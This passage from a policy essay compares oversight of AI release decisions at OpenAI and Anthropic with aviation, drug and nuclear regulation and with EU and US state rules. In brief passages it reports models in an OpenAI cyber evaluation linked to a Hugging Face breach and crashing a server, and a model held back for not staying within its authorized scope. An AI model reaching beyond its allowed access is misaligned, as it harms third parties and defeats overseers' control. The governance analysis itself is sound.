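These results don't prove that chief executives choose weak directors, because the co-opted share rises automatically with tenure and good executives tend to stay longer. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) offer a related explanation in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. In their model, a chief executive who has performed well is hard to replace and can use this to bargain for a less independent board. The directors may be right to want to keep him, but they watch him less closely when he starts to make mistakes.

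*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee, which chooses candidates for the board. Some companies already complied. Those that had to make their boards more independent became more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor performance. Who selects directors therefore seems to matter, at least for how boards respond to financial results. The effect on safety may be different, since a board that is quick to dismiss an executive over weak sales could increase the pressure to launch. Directors can be independent of management without being independent of shareholders, as on bank boards before the financial crisis.

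The share of OpenAI's directors who joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019 has risen from 17% to 82%. When the board removed him in 2023, Toner was the only one of its six directors who had joined after he took the job. By the fall of 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors had, the exceptions being Altman himself and D'Angelo. This doesn't mean that Altman picked all nine or that they are loyal to him, and one of the newest is openly worried about OpenAI's direction. But it would be unwise to treat the board's formal independence as evidence that it would challenge him again.

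### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

Delaying one model is easier than dismissing the chief executive, because hundreds of people are unlikely to quit over a three-week postponement. The Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) power to delay a release may therefore be more useful than the full board's power to dismiss the chief executive, even though it is a smaller power.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, so he would have helped review decisions he was responsible for. He left in September 2024, and the company turned the committee into an independent board committee that could delay releases until certain safety criteria were met, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. Zico Kolter became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led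 US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

The committee's power was only an internal company rule until October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's conditions.

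The memorandum gives the SSC two powers over releases. First, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Second, the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds.

The approval right is the stronger of the two if the committee is slow, but it covers only actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum doesn't define that phrase, and OpenAI has not published the contract. A company lawyer could argue that a new model is a safety matter but a new feature for an old model is only a product decision. The same kind of argument kept launches away from the reviewers of GPT-4.

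The veto also applies to models within the company's own thresholds, so the SSC would not have to accept the chief executive's definition of acceptable risk or wait for a test that proves danger.

California also protects the committee from some changes by management. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum doesn't make the committee's members hard to replace or give them a say in dismissing the staff who inform them.

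The memorandum requires the SSC's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter can still observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security, so he no longer depends on a summary from Altman. But this clause gives him no right to information that executives don't give the directors.

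On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same duty among the department's conditions. This duty would let a director vote for an expensive delay without having to justify it to investors. It does less to restrain a director who wants to launch, because that director can sincerely believe that launching serves humanity.

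### How the committee has used its power

In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes his testimony under oath in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had ended up delaying a launch, and that there had been no pushback.

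Kolter's account is the best evidence so far that a body outside management has affected OpenAI's release dates. It is hard to know how much, because he did not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. If management never resisted, the Safety and Security Committee may have real authority, or it may have asked only for delays that management was willing to accept. A disagreement over an important launch would be a much better test of its authority.

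In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, announced that the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorized scope. The CBS News account doesn't mention the SSC, so it is unclear whether the committee insisted on the decision in private or management reached it alone.

The committee's capacity is a more immediate concern. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation had hired staff to give away money, but it had no chief executive of its own. Its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organization. That is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company's launches, though he was answering a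 question about research staff and may not have been giving his whole view of the Foundation.

The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore assign ten testers to the SSC without Altman's permission. If the committee remains understaffed, the directors will share responsibility with the executives.

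The Hugging Face breach illustrates why staff would help. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about these warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. A power to halt releases could not have prevented an accident during testing unless somebody had told the directors in time.

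### The same people on two boards

In October 2025 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, so most Foundation directors would be supervising themselves. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details of the safeguards protecting the Foundation's independence.

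California's agreement set a one-year deadline for appointing a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government, joined that board and the SSC on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment met the requirement, although the agreement's phrase "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version just requires two directors who are not on the company's board.

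Christiano's views make him an unusual choice for OpenAI's board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described both figures as subjective beliefs. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

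An expert who thinks this way is less likely to overlook a weak safety argument, but he has only one vote on a committee where most members also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement, objects that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. It also argues that the expert's appointment, coming after the Hugging Face breach, looked like public relations. That may be true, but why he was appointed matters less than the information and staff he receives.

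The critics' complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, and their companies are significant OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone voted for private gain. Directors who know the business can also be useful, and people on both boards will hear about a problem sooner than outsiders would. But the SSC was supposed to be protected from commercial pressure, and D'Angelo was one of its original independent members.

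Overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's would matter less if every SSC member served only on the Foundation's board and could be removed only for misconduct. OpenAI could keep its other directors, including those with commercial experience, while the people with the approval right would have no duty to its investors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of board appointments by letting outsiders make many of them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it elects was to increase over time and as Anthropic raised more money,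 until they made up a majority of the board.

The trustees choose their own successors, so a chief executive can't fill the trust with allies as easily as he could fill a committee he appoints. The first trustees included Christiano, who left in 2024, more than two years before he joined OpenAI's board. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. Recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust has chosen several members of the company's board, including the software executive Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

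The trustees are accomplished, but few of them specialize in dangerous AI capabilities. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly requires judging character and independence, but it would not be enough for judging an individual launch, which the trust has no power to approve or veto.

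The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, and Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made clearer how difficult that might be. The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats |
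| F | A company for the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, except where the law requires it |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |

The trust's majority is less secure than it appears in the table. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

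Suppose the trust's three directors want to dismiss Amodei, and the three elected by other stockholders support him. The seventh director then has the deciding vote. If that director sides with Amodei, the trust can't replace the director without the committee's consent. If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three and Amodei stays. The trust can probably prevent the founders from controlling the whole board, but it may be unable to remove a founder if they all oppose it.

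The nominating committee is therefore important. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on it. Stock exchange rules would normally require an independent committee, but the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it. The trust was supposed to make the directors more independent of the founders, but its power over the board also legally allows a founder to help choose them. Guo and Masulis's results suggest that this exemption could make the board less willing to dismiss an executive.

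Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk, as the White House accord of September 2026 calls for. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Coverage of the prospectus doesn't describe a right to halt releases, which California secured for OpenAI's SSC. So outsiders have more control over who becomes a director at Anthropic, but OpenAI's SSC has a clearer written power over releases.

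Anthropic's original design for the trust let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the trust gained more directors. The company defended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. This was reasonable, because nobody else could easily remove five trustees who became incompetent or turned against the mission, but it also made the trust's independence depend on the people it was supposed to restrain.

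Since the listing, Anthropic's founders and employees together appear able to overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 before the directors backed down, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could apparently get their way by voting.

This could still be better than what happened at OpenAI. A vote takes time and leaves a record, and Anthropic's founders may be more cautious than the directors the trust would choose. The listing also gives dissenting directors a new way to make their objections public, because a listed US company must disclose the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies. But employees now own shares with a public price, so they would see within minutes how much a founder's dismissal had cost them.

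The trust should become more powerful if the founders leave. Once most of them have left and their special shares no longer exist, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the directors they elect, and a future chief executive could not rely on the founders' votes. Until then, the trust's power over a chief executive who is also a founder depends largely on whether the other founders and the staff agree with the trust.

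## Approval by outsiders in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

In the US, federal agencies can keep a drug or an airplane design off the market, or shut down a nuclear plant, without the consent of the company's founders, directors or staff. But the agencies rely on evidence that comes mostly from the company they are checking, and they know what a refusal would cost it.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

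The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new airplane design and certifies that each finished airplane is safe to operate. US law has allowed such work to be delegated since the 1920s, and since 2005 a program called Organization Designation Authorization has let the FAA delegate to whole organizations on a larger scale. A manufacturer in the program sets up a unit of its own employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect airplanes on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel, the unit's members are legally distinct from Boeing while they do this work and must act independently of it. Boeing must protect them from interference, but it also pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

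Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the airplane's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the airplane had two, and most pilots did not know the software existed. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is partisan in origin, because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but it draws heavily on records from Boeing and the FAA.

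Those records include a survey that Boeing took of its delegates in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the MAX. Over 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once. They mentioned workload, schedules and confusion between their two roles. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he stressed that 97% understood how to report pressure. That is less reassuring given that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how many delegates gave way to the pressure they perceived.

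The committee also documented four cases in which delegates failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2013 a delegate agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- Four delegates knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds.
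- In 2016 a delegate asked colleagues whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation and what a faulty sensor would do. Both problems were central to the crashes.
- Another delegate knew that Boeing was delivering airplanes with a sensor warning that did not work.

The committee found no evidence that any of these delegates told the FAA about their concerns. Some of them broke no rule, since the FAA did not require delegates to pass on everything they knew about safety. Protecting delegates from pressure would not have solved this problem, because the delegate who raised a concern in 2016 did so only inside Boeing. Anyone acting for a regulator should have to report to it any serious concern that the company has not resolved, even if the concern falls outside the approval they are handling.

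By 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the MAX's certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In March 2016 two Boeing executives approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the airplane. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In some disputes, including one about the MAX's rudder cables, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

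The Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that the delegates were independent enough. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) quotes the auditors' description of a "significant misunderstanding" of the software. Taking work back from the delegates would not by itself have corrected that misunderstanding, because the FAA's own engineers would have needed the same information. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

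### Reform and Boeing's powers now

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It requires the FAA to approve new delegates at aircraft manufacturers and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with them. It also required an expert panel to examine Boeing. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years instead of the five Boeing requested, and insisted that delegates work "free from interference by company management", according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Extends Program Allowing Boeing to Perform Certain Tasks* (2025).

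The panel reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by separating the delegates' unit from its design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 Boeing had also appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser delegates could take concerns to. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who was furloughed. Some engineering delegates had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. Company supervisors who controlled a delegate's pay also took part in the annual audit of that delegate's work for the FAA.

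Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its reforms had worked. Product safety accounted for about 4% of its executives' annual bonus award for 2022. Some FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegates and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A delegate who resists the company can therefore still be overruled if the company persuades someone higher up at the regulator. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including the seven addressed to itself, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

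Boeing has since regained some of the authority it lost. The FAA had stopped it from issuing final certificates for 737 MAX airplanes in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production problems. In August 2023, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, FAA officials overseeing Boeing asked their superiors to let it resume issuing them. Five months later, part of the fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025 (FAA, 2025), and that September it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

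Over the following months, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power to certify all its finished 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The alternation was an unusually direct test of whether a company's own inspectors are as strict as the regulator's. The test was limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and knew the FAA was comparing them, and because it covered only finished airplanes, while the MAX crashes came from a fault in the approved design.

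### Committees that watch drug trials

In medicine, outsiders can intervene long before a product reaches the regulator. Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review results while the trial is running. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, appoints and pays its members. A separate statistician prepares reports comparing patients who received the drug with those who did not. The committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

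The sponsor normally does not see these comparisons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the US, recommended this in its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. If the sponsor's executives knew that the drug was narrowly failing, they could change the trial to improve its chances. They might also reveal the results by accident, and doctors might then stop enrolling patients.

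The committee follows rules agreed in advance, partly because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks five times, each time using the usual 5% limit for a chance result, the probability that at least one check wrongly suggests an effect is about 14%. A common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, therefore requires far stronger evidence early on. With five equally spaced checks, stopping at the first requires a result that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while the limit at the last check is about 4%. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

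The separation can work even when a lot of money is at stake. In late 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent roughly $800 million, in about 15,000 patients. On November 30 its chief executive told investors that the drug would be one of the most important compounds of the generation. Two days later the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial, because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug. The committee could not force this, but if Pfizer had continued, it would have knowingly exposed patients to a drug that appeared to be killing them, and it would still have needed the FDA's approval.

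A committee that can write only to its sponsor is in a weaker position when the two disagree about what to tell the public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which the US government had organized, wrote to both the company and the government, objecting that AstraZeneca might have used outdated data. The government's infectious disease institute made the objection public within a day. AstraZeneca then published an updated figure of 76%. The change was small, but the company made it quickly because the committee had also been able to write to the government.

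### Votes that the drug regulator can override

The FDA also asks advisory committees of outside experts to discuss difficult drug applications and vote in public, but the agency makes the final decision. These committees are the best-measured example of a decision-maker following or overriding outside advice, because both their votes and the FDA's later actions are on record.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports the following figures for new drugs and for new uses of existing drugs.

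| What the committee voted on | Vote | Number of votes | FDA followed the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | In favor | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| New drug | Against | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| New use of an existing drug | In favor | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| New use of an existing drug | Against | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The FDA almost always approved new drugs that its advisory committees voted for, but it also approved a third of those they voted against. Of the 162 new drugs it approved after a vote, 20 (about one in eight) had received a negative vote. These figures do not show that the votes changed many decisions, because FDA staff see the same evidence as the committee. A weak application would tend to receive both a negative vote and a refusal even if the agency ignored the vote.

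An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of recommendations, but was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of these disagreements. The two studies cover different periods and types of decision, and timing may also affect the results. If the FDA refuses a drug after a positive vote and approves it two years later with new data, a researcher could count that as either disagreement or agreement. Together, the studies support the claim that the FDA often departs from its advisers, but not that it consistently favours approval.

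The FDA can also avoid a negative vote from its advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues found that the agency held 50 advisory committee meetings on drugs in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Some of the decline may have been due to the pandemic or to easier applications. But because the FDA can choose when to consult its advisers, they have the same weakness as a company review committee that sees only the launches someone decides to send it.

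The FDA's best-known override of its advisers concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease made by Biogen. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after a monitoring committee's analysis suggested they were unlikely to succeed. The company then analyzed a larger set of data and concluded that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

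The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, through a different route called accelerated approval. This route allows a drug onto the market based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, that effect was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval, so it could say that it had not approved the drug on the evidence the committee rejected. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the 2023 study, which is a possible source of bias in its conclusions, although its counts are easy to check.

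FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen beforehand and prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the committee. The advisers did also see an analysis by the FDA's own statistical reviewer, who disagreed with the favorable interpretation. Later trials of a similar drug found that removing amyloid slowed decline modestly, which gives the FDA's reasoning some support. But the agency changed the standard of evidence after its advisers had said that the drug did not meet the original one. At the invented AI company, this would be like asking experts whether the pathogen filter works, hearing that it does not, and launching anyway because few users are likely to ask about pathogens. That may be a good argument, but the experts should have had the chance to respond to it.

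### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every US nuclear power plant and can order one to shut down. In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at one plant in tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, the NRC told operators of similar plants to inspect their tubes promptly. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, could inspect the tubes properly only while the reactor was off, and it wanted to wait until it refueled the plant at the end of March 2002.

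NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was one of the plants most likely to have cracks, and they drafted an order for it to shut down by December 31 but never issued it. After negotiations, the NRC instead accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down on February 16, almost seven weeks later. In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

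The NRC's inspector general concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that the agency had agreed to wait in large part because it wanted to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, although its rules required only reasonable assurance that the plant was safe to keep it running. NASA managers had similarly demanded proof that the Challenger launch was unsafe, rather than proof that it was safe, but the NRC had no launch date of its own to meet and earned nothing from the plant's electricity.

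The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism, saying the staff had made the decision on safety grounds. The staff had calculated that a few more weeks of operation added little risk, and a regulator should consider costs when the danger is small. But the calculation concerned cracked tubes, and the NRC did not know about the hole. FirstEnergy had given it false information about earlier inspections, which the company admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also criticized the NRC's risk estimate and found that the agency had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant.

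The inspector general's finding matters because the regulator had full legal power and no financial stake. An outsider can come to share a company's priorities just by dealing with it for years and hearing in detail what a delay would cost. The costs of shutting down were certain and FirstEnergy could describe them precisely, while an accident was only a possibility.

### What carries over to AI

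The easiest practice for an AI developer to copy is agreeing on the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The invented company could also copy a version of the drug sponsor's blindness by reserving a final set of dangerous questions and having outsiders tell the product team only whether the filter passed. This would not work for every test, because engineers need detailed results to repair a filter, whereas a drug company does not change its drug during the final trial. The company would also need fresh questions after each failure. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the company can submit slightly altered versions for five independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

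The tests are harder to copy. Doctors broadly agree that deaths are evidence against a heart drug, and they can count them. There is much less agreement about which test results show that an AI model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its developer. Without an accepted test, an outside approver has to negotiate the standard with the company that wants approval. The approval of aducanumab shows that a regulator may change its standard even in a field with decades of experience, and AI evaluators would have many more opportunities to do so.

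Development times also differ. Boeing spent more than five years developing the 737 MAX, so a two-month outside review would have added about 3% to the schedule. If major AI models appear every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, the same review would take up more than half the time between releases. Outsiders could save time by starting their review before training ends. They could also rely on the developer's staff for most of the work, as the FAA does, which makes Boeing's experience more relevant to AI than it might seem. Staff who test models on the outsiders' behalf would need a duty to report unresolved concerns, and the developer should not control their pay.

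An AI company cannot create licensing power for itself. Pfizer's monitoring committee could only advise, but Pfizer also needed a regulator's approval to sell the drug. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so an outside committee at an AI developer would have only the powers that the company gave it by contract. The timing of a regulator's power also matters. The FDA decides before a new drug goes on sale, whereas the NRC would have had to order Davis-Besse to shut down while it was running. A regulator that could act only after an AI model's launch would be in the NRC's position, because customers would already depend on the model and the developer could list what each day of withdrawal would cost.

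Finally, these industries have learned from a long record of failures. The NRC knew to worry about Davis-Besse because another plant had found cracks, and crash investigators could trace both MAX accidents to the same software. AI developers have few severe accidents to check their risk estimates against. Near misses such as the Hugging Face breach can partly make up for this if companies report them in enough detail for others to use. Developers could also adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by having outsiders repeat the company's safety assessment for a random sample of releases, without seeing its conclusion. If the company's testers regularly rated models as safer than the outsiders did, the directors would have evidence for distrusting the testers' ratings before an accident happened.

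## Outside assessors and legal duties for AI developers

Even without a licensing agency, AI developers have some legal duties that affect how they decide on releases. The European Union has gone furthest in describing who inside a company should be responsible for risk. American states have mostly told developers to publish their own rules and follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outside assessors work inside their organizations, on terms the companies negotiated themselves.

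### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission in 2025, explains how a company can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

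The code's safety and security chapter comes close to requiring the three lines model. A company satisfies its commitment on responsibility if it assigns four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks from that work. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and "must not also be responsible for" research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit reports on whether the whole system works.

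Under the code, companies should therefore have both a separate risk function and a role for the board, although a company may argue that a different arrangement works as well. They should also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the code has no rule about who may dismiss the chief risk officer, so a chief executive could follow it and still replace an officer who refused to approve releases too often.

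Under a separate commitment, a company must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, including a safety margin, and "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This rule binds the company as a whole and gives no individual a veto. At the invented company with the faulty filter, the chief executive could still decide, against the head of risk's advice, that missing one dangerous question in fifty was acceptable. That would be harder if the company had already set the limit at one in 500, because he would have to change the safety framework and send the new version to the EU's AI Office, which might ask why the company had raised the limit in the week of a launch.

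The Commission has the strongest power. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. Like the nuclear regulator at Davis-Besse, the Commission would usually have to act against something that customers were already using.

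### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

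These words do not require a separate risk function, a board committee or a veto. A company whose chief executive decides everything alone could comply by saying so. But SB 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if the company does not follow its own framework. If the invented company had published a rule that the head of risk must sign off on every launch, launching without that signature would break the law as well as company policy.

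This gives legal backing to a right the company created voluntarily, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a framework that makes the head of risk only an adviser is much harder to violate. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more to the people who assess risk. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives directors a source of information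 that is harder for the chief executive to control.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. The law does not list outside evaluators, so a tester who took the same concern to METR would have to look for protection elsewhere. This gap matters because developers are inviting evaluators into their offices and asking staff to talk to them.

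New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A head of risk could then have told the chief executive that a launch was illegal, which is a stronger objection than calling it unwise, though still not a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53 and appear to have removed the ban. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but like SB 53 it leaves the company to decide who approves a launch.

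Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. Under laws that let a company write its own framework and report on its own compliance, a breach may stay hidden until something goes wrong. An outside auditor could find that the invented company had launched without the required signature. But an audit requirement does not by itself create a risk function or give anyone a veto, and auditors normally look at decisions the company has already made.

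### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for more than the state laws require, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

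The companies have some freedom in how they interpret the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, while an evaluator usually tests what its models do. A company could therefore hire excellent evaluators and still have nobody from outside checking how it decides on launches.

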